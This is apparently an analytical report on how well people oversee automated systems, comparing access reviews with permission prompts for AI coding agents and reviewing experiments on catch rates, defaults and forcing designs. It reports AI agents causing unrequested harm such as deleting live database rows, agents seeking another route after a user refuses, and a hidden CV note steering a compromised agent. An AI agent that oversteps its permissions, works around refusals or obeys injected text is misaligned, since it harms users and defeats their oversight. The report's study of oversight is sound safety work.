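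In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that people often can't do the oversight that these policies assign to them. He says the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires more than a human signature. If an overseer lacks the information or authority to intervene, that suggests the company or its supplier broke the law, which should help her defence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly treats the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight failed, and holds the company responsible for the frozen accounts. But no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that uses an agent and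 the person who reviews the agent's actions.

Another reply is that imperfect oversight can still prevent harm. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, even people shown the least informative prompt rejected 45% of the harmful requests. The criticism is much stronger when a reviewer catches almost nothing. Whether an overseer is a safeguard or just takes the blame therefore depends largely on the share of harmful requests she catches, which a company can measure.

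Holding people responsible may also make them more careful, provided they can affect the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, some with a support system that narrowed their choice of actions. The support system did not change how much responsibility they assigned to the AI or its developer. The researchers conclude that designers should give overseers the knowledge and influence that moral responsibility requires.

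Reviewers can have too little to lose from a wrong approval and also take too much of the blame, if blame is rare but severe. In the invented example, one excess entitlement in a thousand leads to a fraud. If investigators trace one fraud in ten to the reviewer, and she then loses her job and $100,000 in income, her expected loss from each wrong approval is the $10 assumed above. An expected loss of $10 is too small to change how she reviews a list, but the actual loss would ruin her. Punishment alone would bring her threshold into line with the company's only if she stood to lose $1.5 million. Finding wrong approvals more often, while they are still harmless, would be fairer and probably more effective.

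## How well people catch bad actions proposed by AI agents

Permission prompts are easier to study than access reviews, because a researcher can show someone a dangerous command and record whether they approve it. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026. Their results and usage data from Anthropic test five predictions that follow from the evidence on access reviews.

| Prediction about people who approve an agent's actions | Basis |
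|---|---|
| They approve nearly everything | Reviewers in the European campaign kept 98.7% of the items they decided |
| They miss many of the bad actions | Those reviewers caught at most 65% of the excess if 2% of entitlements were excessive, and at most 5.7% if 22.8% were |
| They catch fewer as prompts repeat | Students rejected fewer risky phone apps after three weeks of similar warnings |
| They drift towards blanket permission | Organisations grant too much access because they want work to run smoothly |
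| They examine larger, meaningful units more closely | A reviewer can judge a job more easily than a technical name such as "FIN-AP-PRL-02" |

The catch rate matters most, and it is the figure that access reviews could not supply.

### Approvals in everyday use

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. The share that users reject therefore fell from 7% to 3%. The company doesn't explain the change. The agent may have become better at proposing what users want, or users may have been reading the prompts less.

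Anthropic says that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click by reflex, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, the approval rate is weak evidence of how well people catch dangerous ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who rejected every dangerous prompt and nothing else would reject 0.1% of prompts. Real users reject 3%, which is 30 times as many, so most of their rejections must have other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach.

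Interviews provide better evidence of people approving actions by reflex. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. Interviews can't show how common this is.

### The drift to blanket permission

Users who are tired of prompts can turn them off. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets certain kinds of commands run without a prompt, and a bypass mode removes permission prompts for a whole session. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand as of June 2026, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

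Some of these rules sensibly save time at little risk, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests without asking. But many are much broader. Anthropic writes that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise about half did, or roughly a quarter of all users.

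Users seem to approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Experienced users may have learned which tasks the agent does well, so giving it more freedom isn't necessarily careless.

Blanket permission also makes the 97% an underestimate of the share of actions users let through, because that figure excludes sessions that bypass prompts. If actions that would otherwise need approval are as common in those sessions as in others, users let through nearly 98% of all such actions.

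*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31 cases, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how risky either problem is, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. They do show that experiments on how people respond to prompts miss many of the users who are harmed, because those users no longer see prompts.

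People may not want to give an AI agent blanket permission at the outset. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Before the day began, 35 of them set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask first, 16 prohibited the action, and ten allowed it outright.

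These participants hadn't yet answered any prompts from the assistant, while many Claude Code users have answered thousands. That fits a gradual drift, though programmers may also be more willing to hand over control. Choosing "ask" also gave Yan's participants little protection, since they approved 133 of the 199 actions (67%) that the assistant asked about and that went beyond their instructions.

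### Plans and single commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, against 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This is consistent with people looking harder at what they understand. A plan describes the agent's proposed actions in ordinary language, while most permission prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the case where users get the least information.

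But a user may reject a plan because she wants to add a requirement or try another approach, not because she has caught an error. The published figure doesn't separate these rejections from rejections of plans that would have done harm.

The two percentages also count different things, because one plan covers many commands. If a user rejects 3% of prompts, and her decisions are independent of each other, the chance that she rejects at least one of 16 prompts is

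1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

If a typical plan replaced 16 prompts, users would object to the plan about as often as they would object to at least one of the prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts follow a plan.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites in an experiment with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not help people as much in stopping such actions once they were visible.

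Plans also omit details, as the step "remove old branches" did in the earlier example. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the exact values the agent later puts into a command.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also directly measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one in one permission prompt. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm. The research company recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI classifier that can block an action before it runs.

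The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone caught six, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

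The check missed 116 commands, and people caught just six of those, or 5%. They caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. The shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce, so the commands that fooled the check were probably harder for people to recognise too. (If the study used only a few different commands, one difficult command could account for much of this. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.)

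Blocking every command that either the tester or the check objected to would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. A second nurse or manager likewise adds little when both reviewers overlook the same errors.

The results also fit the prediction that people catch fewer bad actions as prompts repeat. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through prompts faster and is more likely to reach the fiftieth. So the rejection rate could have fallen because more of the testers late in the sessions were careless, even if nobody's attention declined.

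Repetition within a session accounts for few of the misses. If testers had performed as well throughout as they did early on, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874, so more frequent breaks would not have solved the problem. The testers may not have expected danger, may not have understood the commands, or may already have had a habit of clicking "approve".

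### Would developers do better on their own projects?

With this many testers, the margin of error is small, giving a range of about 12% to 16%. The result is much less certain to apply to people at work. The testers were not risking their own files, and people who know they are in a test environment have less reason to fear a destructive command. A developer might read more carefully when the agent could delete a week of her work.

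Other features of the experiment could have led the testers to catch more bad commands than ordinary users would. They knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes often look like a reasonable next step.

People do catch some of those real mistakes. For an earlier test of its check, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what Anthropic employees wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine, and employees may have stopped some of those nine themselves. But these cases can't be used to calculate how often people catch bad actions, because they exclude any that an employee approved and nobody noticed later.

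Anthropic's other comparison uses real projects. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and an AI model graded the harm in each one and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

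Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results in the announcement that made the automated check the default, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the check outperforms people. Outsiders can't examine the commands Anthropic used. In the same announcement, Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if a person who is paying attention adds more protection than these testers did.

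A larger gap is that the announcement does not give the wrong-rejection rate, the share of harmless commands that the testers rejected. Without it, we can't tell whether the testers failed to recognise danger or were just reluctant to reject commands. The table shows how much d′, which measures how well someone tells good items from bad, depends on the missing rate.

| If testers rejected this share of harmless commands | d′ would be |
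|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 13.6% | 0 |

The 3% is the rejection rate in everyday use, so 0.8 is perhaps the best guess, but that rate comes from different people with different prompts. The same gap affects the check, since a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The check probably did not do this, because an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees in the earlier test.

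### Independent experiments

Researchers outside Anthropic have found higher catch rates in most experiments, under conditions that made bad actions easier to notice. In Yan's study, one group of 34 people approved or denied every action the assistant proposed. Of the 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the participants had set, and seven went beyond those tasks. Participants blocked the unnecessary actions 60% of the time and wrongly rejected the necessary ones 6% of the time.

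Approval rates varied widely between actions. Only seven of the 34 people approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call, and excluding it raises the catch rate to 68%.

Even people who examine actions closely disagree about which are bad. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by programming agents as risky or not. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A measured catch rate therefore depends partly on who decided which actions were bad, especially when the actions are less extreme than Anthropic's planted commands.

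Checking finished code avoids much of this problem, because tests can establish whether a program meets its requirements. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* each supervised a programming agent through six short tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. In a billing task, for instance, the program failed to subtract refunds. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

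Participants did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases. They misread that evidence in five of the 35. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. They fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of that improvement.

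The same study suggests that an obvious failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they fixed one of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, described earlier, allows a similar calculation for agents that look things up on the web. Its 12 participants judged 96 finished answers, half of them wrong. Their accuracy was 72.9% with the existing display and 77.1% with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the existing display and none with the new one.

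Supervision also helped against manipulative websites in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, where participants watched recordings of an agent and could skip ahead if they disagreed with what it did. But Hossain and colleagues note that it narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load.

The lowest detection rates come from a study that didn't ask participants to approve anything. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one job, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour a particular candidate. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output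 looked suspicious.

Three quarters of the people interrupted by an alert still reported nothing odd. Professionals with technical expertise did no better than others. The paper gives two different counts of how many people saw each kind of warning, so its comparison between warnings is less reliable than its finding that few people overall reported anything odd.

The table puts these results beside the least informative prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

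| Study | What people judged | Share that was bad | Catch rate | Wrong-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands during a coding session | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Requests by an office agent | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, every action | Actions by a personal assistant | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Finished code with hidden defects | 33%, plus 33% with visible failures | 39% | Not reported |
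| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, both displays | Finished answers | 50% | 54% | 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Work by a compromised agent | 100% | 9% to 25% noticed something | Not measured |

Rarity could explain much of the gap between Anthropic's testers and the people who approved requests or actions in the other experiments. People soon learn to be suspicious when half of all requests are harmful, but Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. In the visual searches described earlier, making targets rare moved people's rejection threshold by about 0.95 on the z scale. The same shift would reduce the 45% catch rate in Hossain and colleagues' experiment to 14%, almost exactly the rate Anthropic found. The match is partly luck because the people, requests and prompts all differed. But it shows that the results can be consistent, and that the higher rates probably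 overstate how often people catch bad actions in everyday supervision.

### Where the comparison with access reviews fails

If the reviewers in the European campaign had also caught 13.6% of the excessive entitlements, and all their removals were correct, about 10% of the entitlements they decided on would have been excessive. That figure is plausible, but reviewing access is too different from checking an AI agent's actions for it to count as an estimate.

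One difference is that the person who answers a permission prompt can compare the action with her own recent instruction. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had less of this advantage because they weren't working on their own projects.

However, people can know the goal without understanding the command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, all participants had the requirements in front of them, but advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%. Those groups had only seven and six members, but the difference makes sense because a beginner may be unable to tell whether the code meets the requirements.

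Unlike an access reviewer, a developer who rejects an agent's command delays her own work rather than a colleague's. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so she may soon face a slightly different request for the same thing. Approving can then become the easiest way to continue her work.

Permission prompts are only one way people supervise agents. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Someone who approves a bad edit at the prompt might still find it when reading the finished changes. So when people can find and reverse mistakes later, the harm is smaller than a low catch rate at the prompt suggests.

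An excess entitlement can sit unused for years, and each quarterly review is another chance to remove it. But an agent's command takes effect within seconds of approval, and if it deletes a database that has no backup, a later review cannot reverse the deletion.

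## Preselected answers, required reasons and grouped decisions

An organisation can change the review screen while keeping the same reviewers and the same list of entitlements. The software can preselect an answer, require a reason, group related items, or make the reviewer stop and think. The evidence is best for preselected answers, because the researchers who tested them knew the right answer for every entitlement.

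### The experiment with 160 entitlements

Baumer and colleagues asked 102 students in Germany, mostly from business informatics and IT security, to play the busy head of a marketing department. A one-page description explained what the graphic designers, social media staff and event managers do, and mentioned a trainee who had moved from graphic design to social media, much as Okafor moved from payments to invoice entry. The list had 160 entitlements, 80 needed and 80 excessive, and participants could work out every answer from the description.

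Each participant got one of three versions at random, with 34 people in each group. One version had nothing preselected, one had "approve" preselected on every line, and one had "remove" preselected on every line.

| | Nothing preselected | Approve preselected | Reject preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 26 min | 19 min | 21 min |
| Entitlements kept | 57.8% | 58.7% | 51.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 91.9% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
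| Mental demand (−3 to +3) | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Frustration (−3 to +3) | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The groups differed significantly in the number of removals (p = 0.039), mental demand (p = 0.049) and frustration (p = 0.038), but not in any measure of accuracy. Baumer and colleagues don't list time among the significant differences, and it varied a lot within each group, so some of the saving of five to seven minutes may be due to chance.

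Reviewers improved the access list in 99 of the 102 reviews, and nearly all of them did so whatever the screen looked like. On average, excess access made up 50% of the list before the review and 21.6% of the access that reviewers kept.

### Recovering the catch rate

The paper doesn't report how many excessive and how many needed entitlements each group removed, but its averages are enough to work this out. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of needed access that staff still have after the review and the share of disallowed access that they don't have. The second share covers 312 combinations of a person and a right, including 232 that nobody had ever granted or reviewed. An unchanged list therefore scores 87.2%.

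Let x be the average number of excessive entitlements removed and y the number of needed ones. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(80 − y) ÷ 80 + (232 + x) ÷ 312]

With nothing preselected, participants removed 67.5 entitlements on average, so x = 67.5 − y. Their balanced accuracy was 0.919, and doubling it gives

(80 − y) ÷ 80 + (299.5 − y) ÷ 312 = 1.838

1.960 − 0.0157y = 1.838

so y is about 7.8 and x about 59.7. The same steps give the other two columns.

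| | Nothing preselected | Approve preselected | Reject preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, of 160 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| Excessive ones removed, of 80 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 64.3 |
| Needed ones removed, of 80 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 74% | 80% |
| Wrong-rejection rate | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Preselecting "remove" lowered people's threshold for removing entitlements, but their ability to tell excessive ones from needed ones stayed at a d′ of about 1.9. They correctly removed between four and five more excessive entitlements and wrongly removed about five more needed ones. All three groups got between 82% and 83% of the 160 decisions right.

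Balanced accuracy makes the reject group look worse than that. It scores needed access out of 80 and disallowed access out of 312, so one wrong removal cancels out almost four correct ones. A company that fears excess access more than complaints would count a correct removal for more than a wrong one.

One participant in the reject group also removed everything, apparently by leaving the preselected answers alone. Without that person the group's catch rate is still about 80%, but its wrong-rejection rate drops from 16% to 14%. So a single careless student produced two fifths of the apparent rise in wrong rejections. (A student in the approve group did the reverse and kept everything.)

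### Why the paper's own figures point the other way

Baumer and colleagues write that the reject group removed fewer excessive entitlements than the neutral group, which had nothing preselected, but their averages imply that it removed more. The discrepancy comes from how they average the false discovery rate, which here means the share of a participant's kept access that was excessive. They average this share over participants and get 22.9% for the reject group and 21.0% for the neutral group. Pooling all participants' entitlements instead gives 19.0% and 21.9%, respectively.

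The two methods can give different results because the first gives each reviewer equal weight, regardless of how many entitlements they keep. Suppose one reviewer keeps 90 entitlements, 18 of them excessive, and another keeps ten, five of them excessive. Their shares are 20% and 50%, which average 35%, but only 23% of the 100 entitlements they kept are excessive.

The share of excess entitlements among those kept is undefined for the student who removed everything, because that student kept none. If the analysis counted this share as 100%, the other 33 people in the reject group averaged 20.6%, slightly better than the neutral group.

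### Defaults that know something

In the experiment, the preselected answer was the same on every line, so it gave participants no information about any particular entitlement. A real tool would more likely preselect "remove" where an entitlement looked suspicious. To estimate what such a tool could achieve, Baumer and colleagues regrouped the existing decisions. For a default that is always right, they combined the reject group's decisions on excessive entitlements with the approve group's decisions on needed ones. For a default that is always wrong, they did the opposite.

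Reviewers would catch 80% of excessive entitlements if the default were always right, and still catch 74% if it were always wrong. The wrong-rejection rates would be 9% and 16%. The regrouping also confirms the recalculation above, since its predicted removals, 71.2 and 72.1, match the paper's figures exactly. The researchers found no evidence that the default's effect depended on how hard a line was.

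This result suggests that bad defaults do little harm and good ones give little help, but the simulation probably understates both effects. Whichever answer was preselected, participants had to change it for half of their list, so they soon had reason to ignore it. If a default were right 19 times in 20, people would learn to leave it alone, even when it was wrong. In a laboratory experiment, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that people follow defaults more readily than equally informative advice. They also found that acceptance depends on how good people's own information is and on whether the person who sets the default shares their interests.

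Baumer and colleagues had the ten access specialists who estimated that 22.8% of entitlements are excessive also rate design ideas from −2 to +2. The specialists gave preselected answers +2 for coping with the scale and the frequency of reviews, and −2 both for reviewers' lack of knowledge and for human error. They worried that people would adopt the tool's answer without thinking, so that one flaw in the recommendation would cause the same error on thousands of lines. Three of them asked whether accepting a preselected answer is really a decision.

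### Keeping what is already there

The neutral group kept 57.8% of the entitlements when 50% would have been right. These students didn't have a manager's usual reasons for being reluctant to remove access, since nobody would complain to them about a removal and no earlier approver shared the blame. Baumer and colleagues suggest status quo bias as the cause. This bias would also explain why preselecting "approve" made so little difference, since people already leaned towards approving.

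The instructions may offer a simpler explanation. They warned participants that an employee who lost a needed right couldn't work until a "time-consuming" request restored it. They also mentioned the security risk of excess access, but a student who was unsure about a line might reasonably have kept it for the employee's sake. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show other people the same 160 lines as new requests. If those people approved fewer, that would suggest the students kept some lines partly because the employees already had the access.

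### What would change in a company

Half of the entitlements on the students' list were excessive, which is far from any estimate for a real company. With 160 entitlements, either default leaves 80 to change. If only 2% were excessive, a reviewer would have to change about three with "approve" preselected and 157 with "remove" preselected. The "remove" default would then save no time, and the reviewer would soon look for a way to approve everything at once.

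The value of shifting the threshold depends on the reviewer. If the students' rates held for 1,000 entitlements with 20 excessive ones, preselecting "remove" would catch one more excessive entitlement and wrongly remove about 63 more needed ones. The careful reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 16 of 20 and wrongly rejects four of 980, is better at telling the two apart and much more reluctant to remove access. With the same shift of about 0.25 in c, she would catch 17 and wrongly reject eight. At the invented costs of $500 for a missed excess entitlement and $100 for a wrong removal, the extra catches would save roughly $600 and the extra wrong removals would cost roughly $400. A default of "remove" therefore suits reviewers who know the answer but hesitate to act on it, though it mostly produces complaints when reviewers can't tell which entitlements are needed.

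A default can also apply to entitlements that reviewers leave undecided. Reviewers in the European campaign left 3,461 undecided. Removing them all would have eliminated about 70 excessive entitlements and 3,390 needed ones if 2% were excessive, or about 790 and 2,670 if 22.8% were. A missing answer doesn't indicate whether an entitlement is needed, so this default rejects at random, though the threat of removal might make more reviewers answer.

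The researchers found no significant correlation between time spent and accuracy in the experiment. But the six people who finished within six minutes, or about two seconds per line, had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1%, ten points below the score for leaving the list unchanged. Six people is a small group, and if it included the person who removed everything, the other five averaged 82.5%. Still, a company could reasonably recheck reviews done at that speed.

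Participants' self-assessments correlated fairly strongly with their balanced accuracy (0.61), and Baumer and colleagues propose asking reviewers to assess themselves too. But the participants were students who had the page with the answers. A manager who doesn't know what an access right permits may not realize that her decisions are wrong, and the people who missed hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were mostly confident.

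For an AI agent's plan, the choice of default is often implicit. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a tool that lists the assumptions and decisions behind a coding agent's plan and treats each as accepted unless the developer rejects it. The tool works this way because asking developers to confirm every item might only produce more reflexive clicking. One developer interviewed for the paper described pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" when an agent kept asking. Judging by the students' results, accepting by default should reduce accuracy only slightly as long as people read the items. However, the screen looks the same whether a developer read an assumption and agreed with it or never scrolled that far.

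### Reasons that people must type

If approving is too easy, an obvious response is to require more effort, such as a written reason for keeping a high-risk right. The specialists rated this kind of extra effort +1 for reviewers' lack of knowledge, human error and exceptional cases, and −1 for scale and frequency. They thought it would improve decisions a little but take longer.

One specialist's organisation required a note for each reviewed authorisation, and "one user just put question marks for every note". This is one anecdote, and nobody in the study measured how requiring reasons affects the catch rate or the wrong-rejection rate. The specialists were sure only that it adds time.

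The costs from the earlier example suggest that the effort alone would do little. If a reviewer loses $30 from a wrong rejection and $10 from a wrong approval, she removes an item when she is more than 75% sure that it is excessive. Now let w be the cost to her of writing a reason before she may approve. Rejecting is cheaper for her when

p > (C_r − w) ÷ (C_r + C_a)

A reason that takes one minute to write costs her $1, so her threshold drops from 75% to 72.5%. Typing only a question mark takes her almost no time, so the threshold stays at 75%. If the tool requires a reason only for removals, the threshold rises to 77.5% and she leaves more excess access in place. If it requires one for both answers, the effects cancel out.

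Requiring a reason could still help if the question makes the reviewer look something up. A reviewer can answer "Why does Okafor need this?" with a stock phrase such as "needed for his job", but "When did he last release a payment?" has an answer that someone can check, and finding it may settle the case. Similarly, a developer who must justify approving the step "remove old branches" in an agent's plan can type "fine", but one who must state whether the step touches the shared server has to find out. No experiment described here has compared the two kinds of question.

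### Decisions in groups

The specialists gave grouping eight out of a possible ten points across the five difficulties, a score matched only by the reputation of the team running the review. They expected grouping to reduce the workload and errors, because a reviewer who has understood one line in a group already partly understands the next. Two of them pointed out that someone has to set up the groups first.

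Some groups let a reviewer settle many decisions by answering one question. When an employee leaves, the reviewer only has to confirm that the person no longer works there, and all of their access can be removed. If the tool in the European campaign had sent the manager all the access of the two people who had left, she would have removed the four rights that the system administrator approved. Grouping would have raised the catch rate without adding wrong rejections, because all the rights in the group were wrong for the same reason.

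Okafor's access is harder to group. He has, say, ten entitlements and needs nine of them. If his manager must decide on the whole group at once, she can either keep the payment right along with the others or remove them all and stop him from working. If 2% of entitlements are bad and the errors are scattered independently, about 18% of groups of ten contain at least one bad entitlement (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and nearly all of those also contain good ones. Arranging the lines by person still helps her, because an invoice clerk's right to release payments looks odd next to the rest, but she has to be able to remove a single line.

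Baumer and colleagues also suggest grouping by risk, with a different default for each group. The tool might preselect "approve" for harmless utility software and "remove" for access to servers, with a warning. This lowers the threshold for removing access where wrongly keeping it does the most harm, and avoids wrong rejections elsewhere. The design is sensible in theory, but the only evidence for it is the specialists' ratings. These are opinions about expected effects, and the researchers adjusted them slightly after comparing the arguments.

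*When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested 48 people who supervised an AI agent through long tasks. Confirming the agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end cut the time to complete a task by 13.5%, and 81% of the participants preferred it. These results don't show whether people caught more of the agent's mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues did count errors when they compared a full log with a version that linked the same facts by their combined effect. With the linked version, approvals of requests that were harmful only in combination with earlier steps fell from 29 to 22 of 80, or about nine percentage points. Approvals of requests that were plainly harmful on their own fell by almost as much, from ten to seven of 40, or about eight points. If the linking itself helped, it should have helped most with the first kind of request. The numbers are small, but there is no sign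 in them that people had become better at connecting the steps.

In a plan, the natural group is a set of steps with the same consequence, such as all those that alter the shared server. A developer who would refuse every step in the group can refuse them together. Like Okafor, she also needs to be able to strike out a single step.

### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts a quick judgment, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before a medical diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether such designs stop people from following bad advice from an AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in three of the 12 scored questions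 its suggestion was wrong because it had missed the main source of carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the researchers pooled them. The table covers the first half of the task, finding the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
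|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

If following wrong advice counts as approving a bad item, the forcing designs raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%. About half of the people who rejected the advice then chose another wrong ingredient. Participants with no AI did much better on the questions where the AI's advice was wrong than participants who used the forcing designs.

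Overall accuracy barely moved, although accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of the questions that the AI got wrong. On its own, that would have added almost five points to the total. The averages therefore imply that people did worse when the AI was right, with about 67% right answers instead of 72%, so the wrong-rejection rate probably rose by about five points. This estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages, but the catch rate seems to have risen by more. That would mean that people also got slightly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which didn't happen when "remove" was preselected.

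Participants disliked the forcing designs that helped them and found them more complex. Those who trusted the AI more and liked the system better did worse on the questions where the AI was wrong. The benefit on the full task was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists measure as "need for cognition".

Later tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people use AI advice, lists it among the interventions that had a positive influence, while many others had no effect or made things worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that forced pauses reduced reliance on bad advice and improved final decisions when the tool imposed them only at moments of high trust. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. Three forcing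 designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Making people stop and think works only if they know something relevant to the decision. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study knew roughly what bread and rice contain. A reviewer who pauses for 30 seconds over "FIN-AP-PRL-02" will know no more about it afterwards, and pausing that long on each of 84 lines would take her 42 minutes.

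### Questions about an agent's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea directly to plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or steps that didn't belong.

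Before giving their final verdict, one group only had to click "Proceed". A second group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A third had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. The last group did both tasks. The software did not check whether any of the answers were right.

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who imagined a failure missed the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they wrongly rejected the two sound plans. Participants found the what-if question more helpful.

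A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the first. It gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, with odds of a correct verdict less than half those of the "Proceed" group. It also reports higher accuracy on the plans with errors, where the unadjusted accuracy was lower. Coding wrong verdicts as right ones would explain both reversals, and would mean that the assumptions question did significantly better than the "Proceed" button. As published, the results show only that the choice of question matters and that asking two questions is no better than asking the right one.

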